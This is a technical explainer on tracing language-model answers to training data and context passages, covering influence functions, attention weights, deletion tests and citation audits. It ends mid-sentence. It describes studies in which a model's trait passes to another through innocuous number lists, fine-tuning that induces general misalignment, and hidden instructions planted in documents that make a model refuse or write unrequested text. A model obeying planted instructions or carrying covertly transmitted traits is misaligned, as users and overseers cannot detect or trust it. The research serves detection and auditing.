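Other tools search the training data for the answer's own words. The Allen Institute for AI released one such tool, OLMoTrace, in 2025 for its open OLMo language models. It searches trillions of training tokens within seconds for passages that match the response word for word, favouring long, unusual ones, and displays the documents that contain them. Its developers warn that these documents may not have caused the response and may not support it.

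How much a match shows depends on how likely the model would have been to write those words without having seen them. A match for "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" shows that the sentence was available in training, but a model could have learned to write it from thousands of other documents. A match for 30 words of an obscure travel blog is different. If a model that had never seen the text would guess each next word correctly a third of the time, it would produce the whole passage about once in 200 trillion attempts. The match is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on those words, although the search can't show which copy it learned them from.

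The lack of a match shows much less, because a model can learn a date from a table, a translation or a paraphrase and then state it in a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data. The removal experiments suggest that a model can also work out an answer from documents that don't contain it.

Searching by meaning instead of exact words helps find paraphrases, but it is harder than it sounds. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) tests it with FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Given a prompt, a model's response and a collection of documents, a search method must rank the documents by how well they support the response. The collection includes "anti-documents", which cover the same topic but leave out the facts needed for the answer. An anti-document about the Suez Canal, for instance, might describe the opening ceremony without giving the year.

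Across nine open models, the strongest of seven existing search methods had an average recall of 35.0% in its top ten results. A new ranking model, trained partly on anti-documents, reached 52.2%. This helps auditors who want to check a response against its likely source. But recall on FakeWiki measures whether a method finds the supporting article, not what the model would have answered without it. A method that finds supporting articles accurately could still miss the examples that mattered most in the retraining tests.

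### Traits that no document mentions

Searching for supporting documents makes even less sense for traits, such as a hostile tone or a tendency to flatter, because a model can pick up a trait from documents that never describe it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on toxic language in a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10% of documents that EK-FAC ranked as most responsible reduced toxic output by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

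The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and with odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored small groups of tokens instead and suppressed the toxic ones during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency. As in CATT, the useful evidence was in a few tokens, and averaging over whole documents hid it.

Unlike toxic passages, which are recognisable once found, some training text shapes a model without giving a reader any clue. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that they contained only numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Number lists from a model without the instruction did not have this effect,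 so the first model's lists contributed to the preference even though a search for owls would not find them.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, and the mathematics suggests why. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + Δ the teacher's. If J is the table of how each output on the number lists changes with each weight, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step of size η, which reduces the squared difference between the outputs, moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this movement with Δ is

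η · |JΔ|²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any text moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them. Suppose the teacher acquired its love of owls through a small training step that lowered its loss on sentences about loving owls. Moving in the same direction lowers the student's loss on those sentences too. If the two models start from different weights, Δ no longer represents the trait alone, and the argument fails.

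This dot product is closely related to the one in TracIn, so an influence method could in principle trace the owl preference to the number lists, which a word search could not do. But each list's effect would be tiny, and the method would have to distinguish it from the effects of everything else in the training data.

The choice of query also matters, because a single response is a poor stand-in for a trait. If someone uses one flattering reply about poetry as the query, an influence method may return documents about poetry. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response with a direction inside the network. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text, and researchers can often find a direction v in them that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". If a is the list of activations at one layer for a test prompt, v · a measures how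 strongly the trait is present. The score of a training example z is then

∇(v · a) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

with the gradients taken with respect to the weights. This is the ordinary influence function, with the strength of the trait in place of the loss on an answer.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, which contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mistakes in maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had another language model rate how evil its responses were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The experiment shows that removing the examples it chose changed the trait, which a test of whether a method finds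 planted examples cannot show.

The full method takes about as long as an ordinary influence function, 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples. Kowal and colleagues show that two faster methods are rough approximations of it. Both leave out the Hessian and the calculation of how the weights affect the activations. One, called projection difference, compares the training response y with the response y′ that the model would have written itself:

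v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where x is the prompt. This took 142 seconds. The other, called vector filter, drops the model's own response and uses only v · a(x, y), which took 57 seconds. In many of the tests, these approximations did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

The vector filter can overrate a training example when the model already behaves like it. An example of hostile writing would get a high score even if the model would have written something equally hostile and training on it would change little. Number lists from an owl-loving model could get a low score even if training on them would teach a love of owls, since they might not activate the owl direction at all. The bad examples in the four datasets had faults that a careful reader could recognise, so the tests don't show whether either approximation would find training data that carries a trait without any visible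 sign of it.

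## Do attention weights show which passage the model used?

Raw attention weights are a poor guide to which passage a model used, but they become much more informative once researchers calibrate them against the effects of deleting text. The model computes these weights every time it generates a token, and they set how much each position in the text draws on the positions before it. A heat map of the weights can therefore suggest which passage an answer came from. Making one takes almost no extra computation, whereas deletion tests need extra runs of the model.

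### Queries, keys and values

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three further vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, a head takes the dot product of that position's query q with the key kⱼ of each token so far. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to one:

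sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

Here d is the length of the list q. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, using these weights:

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Token j therefore contributes αⱼvⱼ, which depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose a model is about to write the year the Suez Canal opened, and one head draws on just two tokens:

| Token | Score | Weight | Value vector | Contribution |
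|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | 2 | 0.73 | (0.2, 0) | (0.15, 0) |
| "1869" on page 2 | 1 | 0.27 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.54) |

The first token has nearly three times the weight of "1869" but contributes only about a quarter as much to the output. A heat map of the weights would highlight the wrong token. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists correcting for vector size among several proposed fixes for attention-based explanations. Even a large contribution may not affect the answer if later layers don't respond to it.

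### The 2019 dispute

The best-known argument about attention as an explanation comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied much simpler models. These were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single layer of attention that combined the results into one prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

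The study used Kendall's τ to compare word rankings based on attention, gradients and leave-one-out. Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of about 0.43 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out. For one class of newsgroup posts, the figures were 0.07 and 0.06. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

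Jain and Wallace then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", while an alternative set highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives were common. The main exception was patients the model classified as diabetic, probably because a few highly indicative words in their records determined the prediction.

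Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set new weights by hand for each text, whereas a network computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest. They had therefore not shown that any actual model would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. If a classifier reduces a 179-word review to a single number, many different weightings will give the same result.

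Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. On two news datasets, giving every word equal weight hardly lowered performance, so attention could not explain much there. They also trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. These models did match the predictions, but their weights could not differ from the originals as much as when Jain and Wallace set them separately for each text.

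Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitating model's weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. They concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that the existence of alternative explanations should worry anyone who wants a single faithful one.

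The existence of alternative weights is not a strong objection to using attention to identify which passage a model used, because a model that could have answered from page 4 may still have answered from page 2. The weak agreement with leave-one-out matters more, since it means the weights poorly predicted the effect of deleting words. But leave-one-out itself misses redundant words, which attention may correctly give weight to.

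The exact correlations don't carry over to today's language models, but one of Jain and Wallace's comparisons helps explain how those models behave. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that kept each word separate until the attention layer, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose from about 0.43 to 0.67. In a recurrent network, the vector at "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position is partly attention to those words.

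### Obstacles in language models

Language models mix information between positions in every layer. After a few layers, the vector at the full stop that ends page 2 may contain the year, and a later head can read it there without giving any weight to "1869". Page 2's vectors can also contain information from page 1, because page 1 came earlier in the context. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this mixing by combining the weights of successive layers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared rollout, last-layer attention and average attention with a new method on Llama-3.1-8B, by masking the tokens that each ranked highest. The new method identified the important tokens more accurately than the other three.

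Models also give a great deal of weight to tokens that contribute little. In the usual case, called an attention sink, heads give most of their weight to the first token of the text, whatever it is (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). A head's weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is useful to it, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that putting them on a token with a small value vector leaves the model's representations almost unchanged. In the five models that *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined, the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, much like the one in the table above.

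Correcting for the sink by leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights can mislead. A head that put 98% of its weight on the sink and 2% on page 2 would then seem to draw entirely on page 2. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent evidence that the sink, besides absorbing spare weight, carries information about the whole input that affects what the model writes.

Models also have far more heads than anyone can inspect for each answer. Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, has 1,024. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified what each of them does on passages from novels and found that almost every head mixes several operations. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the attention weight outside the sink. Averaging all the heads combines those that copy from passages with those that track grammar or nearby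 words.

The choice of output token also matters. Abbas and colleagues cite a study of one model with 8 billion parameters in which shallow rules of thumb determined the citations, in a process parallel to the one that produced the answer. Attention measured at the citation mark "[2]" may therefore reveal little about where "1869" came from.

Even attention to the right words doesn't show that they affected the output. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a model not to use a particular word and compared its attention when it avoided the word and when it used it. The weights were almost the same. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model avoided it and 0.011 when the model used it, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

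Attention still contains some information about whether a model is using its context at all. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) used the average attention to the context in each layer to detect answers that a model gave from memory. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.85 for a Mistral model and 0.78 for a Llama model.

### Heads that copy from the context

Some attention heads are much more informative than average. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that copy text from the context into the answer. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park, and asked the model about it. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token, the head gives its largest weight to the same token in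 the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies, averaged over about 600 tests.

Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads. They masked the highest-scoring ones, which stops them from contributing to the output. Masking 50 heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the hidden-sentence test below 50, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. Without its retrieval heads, a model might recommend the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich.

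Masking retrieval heads also lowered F1 scores on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another. It hardly affected performance on exam questions that the model answered directly from memory. When an unmasked model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the attention sink.

*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to paragraph-length answers. When the researchers masked 100 retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B, the share of statements supported by the supplied documents fell from 80.1% to 35.6%. Masking other heads at random had no significant effect. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that increasing some heads' attention to relevant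 words improves language models' translations.

Masking shows that a model needs these heads to use its context, which a heat map could not show, but it doesn't establish where a particular answer came from. A retrieval head might attend to "1869" on page 2 while the model recalls the year from memory, and masking the head for that answer would cut off the other pages too. The retrieval score also depends on exact copying. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still defines it by matching tokens, so it can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or draw a conclusion from it.

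### Fitting attention to the effects of deletion

Instead of choosing heads by what they copy, researchers can learn how far to rely on each one. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with a method called AT2. The score of a source s is

θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + … + θₘaₘ(s)

where m is the number of heads, aₕ(s) is the total weight that head h gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is a coefficient for that head.

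Suppose a model has two attention heads. The first gives page 2 a weight of 0.6 and page 4 a weight of 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average gives page 4 the higher score, 0.45 to 0.35. But if we multiply the first head's weights by a coefficient of 3 and the second's by 0.1, then add the results for each page, page 2 has the higher score, 1.81 to 0.38.

The coefficients come from deletion experiments:

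1. Take 2,000 examples of prompts and the model's responses.
2. For each example, make 32 random deletions, each removing about half the tokens of the context, and measure how probable the original response remains.
3. Choose the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens correlates as closely as possible with the response's log-odds.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. AT2 can then score the sources of a new response in less than half the time of a single run.

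The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. They measured how far the response's log-probability fell when they deleted the five highest-scoring sources, and computed the LDS for random deletions. ContextCite's approach needs at least 32 deletions for every new response to perform about as well as AT2. Plain averaging did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. The coefficients also worked on tasks they had not been fitted to. On questions that required combining two passages, keeping only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers.

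A raw attention weight describes one step inside the network, so using it to identify the answer's source requires a further inference. An AT2 score predicts how deleting a passage would affect the model's output, so anyone with access to the model can check the score by deleting the passage. But AT2 also has the weaknesses of deletion tests. Trinh and colleagues tested four other context attribution methods and found that a passage's scores changed when the model had also learned the passage's content in training. AT2 would probably have the same problem, because its coefficients are fitted to similar effects.

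The method's scores are additive, so they can't represent two passages that matter only together. Attention also helps determine the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one the model chooses. If a model gives "1869" a probability of 0.5 and "1867" 0.4, it may attend to passages supporting each year, and a passage that says 1867 could get a high score for the answer "1869".

### Finding evidence the model didn't need

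*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) also found that methods that go beyond raw attention work better. It removed the five image regions that each method ranked highest for a model's answers to maths problems. The resulting drop was 0.08 for random regions, 0.31 for raw attention, 0.72 for a gradient method and 1.05 for the best method. Raw attention did better than chance but missed much of the image content that affected the answers.

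*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) adapts AT2 to classifiers built from language models, which choose among fixed answers without writing text. It fits coefficients to leave-one-out effects on 44,747 questions and uses attention from several positions at the end of the prompt. On 3,279 other questions, the method was better than AT2, raw attention, ContextCite and leave-one-out at finding the evidence people had marked. It added 2–7% to the running time, while leave-one-out took more than 30 times as long.

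The new method was trained only on leave-one-out effects, but it did better than leave-one-out when the context contained duplicate evidence or when the model could answer without the context. The two performed about equally when a single passage could change the prediction. The new method could also find the evidence for the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

For duplicates, this may measure even contribution better than leave-one-out does, since the model may have drawn on both copies. But if a model answers from memory, a high score for a page containing the answer correctly indicates that the page supports the answer, and may wrongly suggest that it contributed. Cheng and colleagues say they want the passages relevant to the question, whether or not these influenced the model. Human-marked evidence is the right standard for that purpose, but it can't show whether the scores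 predict how deleting a passage would change the answer.

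## Does deleting a passage reveal whether the answer came from it?

If deleting a passage makes a model's answer much less probable, the answer depended on that passage, but a small change doesn't show that the model didn't use it. Most methods for tracing an answer to its context still rely on deletion, including AT2, which calibrates attention weights against the effects of deleting passages.

### One sentence at a time

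Leave-one-out measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls when we delete one passage or sentence. Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the context has three sentences:

- A: "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869."
- B: "Work on the canal began in 1859 and took ten years."
- C: "Egypt also exports cotton."

With all three passages, the model gives "1869" a probability of 0.98. Without A, the probability falls to 0.27, so A's score is log(0.98/0.27), or about 1.29. Without B, it falls to 0.95, so B's score is about 0.03. C's score is 0.

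Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use three shortcuts to avoid a full run of the model for every sentence:

- **Reusing calculations.** A language model processes text from left to right, so deleting the fortieth sentence doesn't change its calculations for the first 39. Storing and reusing them should halve the work, and made the method about 1.6 times faster in practice.
- **Starting with paragraphs.** The method deletes whole paragraphs first, then tests single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, keeping the top two means 20 deletions instead of 50, and the last ten use a much shorter context.
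- **Using a smaller model.** A small model from the same family measures how each deletion changes the probability of the large model's answer. The scores from Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion weights had correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-weight model.

Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so scoring the context takes about a thirtieth of the time the model needed to write the answer. Liu and colleagues tested whether the fast version still found the passages with unusually high exact scores. The fast version was as accurate as ContextCite, a method based on random deletions, and used far less computation.

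The small model may not know facts that the large one learned in training. Deleting page 2 could then make "1869" improbable for the small model without affecting the large one. On one dataset, the shortcuts preserved agreement with human-marked evidence better than agreement with the large model's own scores, possibly because small models depend more on the context. If so, their scores are a better guide to which passages contain the answer than to which passages the large model needed.

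### Random sets of sentences

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes many sentences at once:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make 32 or more shortened versions of it, tossing a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it.
3. For each version, measure the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Log-odds can take any value, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
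4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds as b + w₁v₁ + … + w_dv_d, where vᵢ is 1 if the version keeps sentence i and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Use each weight wᵢ as the score of sentence i.

The fit uses the lasso, a form of regression that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d|. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because few sentences usually matter. For 95% of the statements that Llama-3-8B wrote in answer to questions from one dataset, at most six sentences changed the statement's probability by a factor of two or more when deleted. The number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences, so 32 deletions can be enough for a context of 98 sentences.

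In the Suez example, sentence C makes no difference, so four rows cover all eight possible versions of the context:

| Sentences kept, apart from C | Probability of "1869" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| A | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| B | 0.27 | −0.99 |
| Neither | 0.12 | −1.99 |

Keeping A raises the log-odds by about 4.9 and keeping B raises them by about 1, whether or not the other passage is kept. If we fit the model to all eight versions without the penalty, the weights are 4.91 for A, 0.97 for B and 0 for C, and the predictions are within 0.02 of every value in the table. The penalty would shrink the weights slightly.

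Each weight in this fit is the average effect of adding one sentence to every possible set of the others. The Shapley value also averages over these sets, but it counts each set size equally, whereas ContextCite counts each set equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried the Shapley version and found that ContextCite identified sentences with larger effects, particularly when they made few deletions.

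Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite in two ways. The top-k drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when they delete the k highest-scoring sentences together. The linear datamodeling score works as it does for training data, except that they delete random sets of sentences from the context instead of retraining the model. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out is the best possible method for k = 1, since it measures that drop directly, but it doesn't account for how deletions combine.

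These results are from 2024 and mostly cover models with about 4 billion and 8 billion weights, although a smaller test on a 70-billion-weight model gave similar results. ContextCite predicted the effects of deleting single words less well, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

### What else the model might have written

Both methods measure only the probability of the words that the model actually wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, instead compare the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Their method, ARC-JSD, deletes one sentence at a time and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities with the sentence, P, and without it, Q. If M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

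½ · Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum covers all possible tokens. The result is 0 bits if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. A sentence's score is the sum of the divergences over the tokens of the answer.

Suppose a model gives "1869" and "1867" a probability of 0.5 each, and deleting a sentence replaces "1867" with "1896" at the same probability. The leave-one-out score is 0 because the probability of "1869" hasn't changed, but the divergence is 0.5 bits. However, the divergence is never negative. If a page gives the date as 1867 and deleting the page makes "1869" more probable, leave-one-out gives the page a negative score, while ARC-JSD gives it a positive one, as if it had contributed to the answer.

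Li and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on three question-answering datasets. ARC-JSD's top-ranked sentence matched the evidence marked in the datasets more often than those of earlier methods, by about 10.7% on average, and ARC-JSD was up to three times faster. It still needs a run for every sentence, so ContextCite with 32 deletions takes less computation for long contexts, though ContextCite was less accurate. The marked sentences are those that support the right answer, so the test shows that the sentence with the largest effect is usually a supporting one. It doesn't measure how well the scores predict the effects of deletion.

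*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes MIRAGE, a method that starts by deleting the whole context. At each position in the answer, it compares the next-token probabilities with and without the context, then picks out the tokens where they differ most. In "The Suez Canal opened in 1869", it might pick out only the year.

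The next step uses gradients instead of deletion. If the model would have written "1867" without any context, MIRAGE calculates how sensitive the difference

p("1869") − p("1867")

is to a small change in each token of the context. It then cites the documents that contain the most influential tokens, for instance the top 5%. Because the first step removes all the pages together, it can detect that the model needed the context even when several pages give the same year. But the gradients describe the effects of tiny changes to a page, which may differ from the effect of deleting it, and they require access to the model's weights.

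Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE in five languages against people's judgements of whether a document supported an answer. It agreed with those judgements 83.4% of the time, and 86.7% after the researchers tuned one threshold on 142 annotated examples. A separate model with 11 billion weights, trained to judge whether one text implies another, scored 84.2% with the help of machine translation. When the language model Zephyr wrote longer answers to everyday questions, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 score of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own. For LLaMA 2, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0.

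These tests also measure whether a document supports the answer. In one example, a model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, but according to the retrieved document, the code stops the siren after an alarm has gone off. MIRAGE identified no source, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the answer. But the model could have misread the document, in which case the document contributed to the answer. Deleting the document and measuring the change would be a better test.

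### Training a model on deletion scores

Deletion can also provide a training signal for models that write their own citations. In *SelfCite* (2025), Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a citation by adding two quantities. For a statement r, a context C and a set of cited sentences E, they are

- necessity: log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- sufficiency: log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The term log p(r | C) cancels, so the reward is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E). The reward is high if the model is likely to make the statement r given only the cited sentences E, but unlikely to make it given only the rest of the context C.

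They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite sentences by number. For each statement, they had the model write ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the citation F1 score from 73.8 to 77.5 on a benchmark of long documents. Training the model to prefer the better citations raised the score to 77.9 without the extra sampling, and using both methods raised it to 79.1. ContextCite, applied to a similar model, scored 64.3 with 32 deletions and 68.9 with 256.

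The highest-reward citations tended to be slightly longer, so without a correction for length, the model learned to cite too much text, and its F1 on one dataset was 60.5 instead of 71.5. Chuang and colleagues corrected for this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations, so that the preferred ones were not longer on average.

GPT-4o assigned the F1 scores by judging whether the cited text supported each statement. The experiment therefore shows that a reward based on contribution can improve how well citations support statements, but it doesn't show how often the trained model cites the sentences it used. The reward also doesn't discourage unnecessary citations when the model already learned the fact in training. For example, if the model learned that the canal opened in 1869, the statement is about as probable given only the cited page as given everything except that page,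 so every possible citation gets a reward near zero.

The reward encourages the model to cite every copy of a duplicated page. Suppose pages A and B are copies of the same page, and the answer "1869" has probability 0.98 with both, 0.95 with either alone and 0.05 with neither. Citing only A gives a reward of log(0.95/0.95) = 0, because the answer is just as likely with B alone as with A alone. Citing both gives log(0.98/0.05), or about 2.98.

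### When the scores mislead

Deleting random sets of sentences handles duplicates better than leave-one-out, but only if there are few of them. If five sentences each give the year and any one is enough, their effect shows up only when a deletion removes all five. If each sentence has a 50% chance of being deleted, all five are removed once in 32 deletions on average, and about 36% of the time a set of 32 deletions never removes them all. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before measuring anything, which works for copied text, but paraphrases are harder to find.

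Low scores are therefore easy to misread. Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. When five pages in the context repeat the same date, every sentence could score below that threshold even if the model copied the date from one of them.

One of their examples shows a similar problem. The question asks for the birth date of the person who was part of the Swedish pop group Ratata. The sentence giving Mauro Scocco's birth date scored 18.64, while the sentence identifying him as the group's singer scored only 0.11. A model that didn't already know of Scocco would need a sentence linking him to Ratata to answer the question, but another sentence also did so, and deleting this one therefore made little difference.

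Like the Shapley value, ContextCite's weights can be the same whether either of two sentences is enough to produce the answer or the model needs both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the linear model's predictions on a few deletions not used to fit it, which would at least reveal a poor fit.

Deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a context mentions John, then Charlie, and then a "he" who sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so the score for the Charlie sentence includes the effect of changing the next sentence's meaning. Random deletions remove about half the sentences, so they often produce disjointed texts unlike anything a user would supply. The model's behaviour on these texts may be a poor guide to how it treated the original.

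Keeping the answer fixed causes further problems. If a response says that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the age may seem to have no source in the context, because the model can still work it out from the birth year earlier in the response. The answer's probability can also fall after a deletion because the model would now word the same claim differently.

When two sources are available, none of the scores identifies which one supplied the answer. Deleting a page removes its support for every possible answer, but doesn't force a choice between the page and the model's memory. In a test by Abbas and colleagues, ContextCite was no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from memory or from the context.

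### What a large drop shows

A large drop is much easier to interpret than a small one, because the two prompts differ only in the deleted text. Planted instructions are a good test, since the experimenter knows what caused the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues made a model refuse a request or write something the user hadn't asked for by hiding instructions in documents. In one set of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90.

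In one apparent error, a model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester's death instead of to the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text, so the attribution was probably right and the experimenters were probably wrong to assume that the planted text caused the refusal. ContextCite was less reliable when the attack had only a subtle effect, such as making a model call a pool player a specialist in the wrong version of the game.

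A high score is good evidence that a passage mattered, given everything else in the prompt. The score applies only to that prompt, because adding another page can change it.

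## How often do cited pages support the answer?

Anyone can open the pages a chatbot cites, whereas few users can run deletion tests on its answer. Audits of AI search tools find that most links lead to a real page on the right subject. However, the linked page doesn't fully support between a quarter and three quarters of the cited statements, depending on the system and the test.

### How citations get into an answer

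Many chatbots write citations as they answer. The retrieved pages are numbered in the context, and the model generates a marker such as "[2]" the same way it generates any other text. Its choice of page can be crude. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models given five documents for each biomedical question cited only the first two 81.8% of the time.

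Other systems write a draft first and then find a page to cite for each sentence. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods that cite afterwards with four that cite during writing, nearly all using the same Llama model with 8 billion weights. Human annotators found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of answers when the model cited afterwards and in 69% when it cited during writing. On a set of factual claims, citing during writing scored higher on correctness (94% against 75%) but much lower on coverage (27% against 74%).

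Saxena and colleagues conclude that citing while writing the answer favours precision and citing afterwards favours coverage. Their numbers are hard to interpret because they define recall and coverage in almost the same way. They define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a correctness of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, and the coverage of 27% must measure something else. Adding a search step made a clearer difference, raising the correctness of citations written during the answer from 27% to 77% on the same claims.

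Some products also mark the exact text that a citation refers to. Anthropic's Citations feature, for example, returns the position of the cited characters in the source document (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, *Cited but Not Verified*, 2026), so software can confirm that a quotation is genuine. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), seven of nine recent models backed at least 96% of their clinical claims with a word-for-word quotation, under the most lenient rule for matching quotations to claims.

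A genuine quotation may not support the claim. *Interaction-finder* describes a tool that searches biology articles for associations, such as those between genes and diseases. The tool found 98% of about 200,000 quotations in the source texts and discarded the rest. When the researchers read one of the passages it kept for each of 60 topics, 54 supported the association.

### Measuring support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) introduced a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement meets this standard if a reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, [statement]." Human annotators applied it to conversational answers, summaries and descriptions of tables.

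Human annotation is slow, so researchers often use an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) used one to build ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for text with citations. ALCE has two main citation measures:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited pages, taken together, entail.
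- Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. A citation fails if the sentence lacks full support. It also fails if its page doesn't entail the sentence alone and the other cited pages do so without it.

Suppose a system answers: "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of work [1][2]. It is 193 kilometres long and has no locks [3]." Page 1 gives the opening date and the ten years of work, and page 2 gives only the opening date. Page 3 mentions that the canal has no locks but doesn't give its length.

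Page 1 entails the first sentence, but page 3 doesn't entail the second, so recall is 1/2. The citation to page 1 passes. The citation to page 2 fails because page 2 covers only half the sentence and page 1 covers all of it. The citation to page 3 fails because the length has no support. Precision is therefore 1/3. The F1 score, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) reports as an overall measure, is

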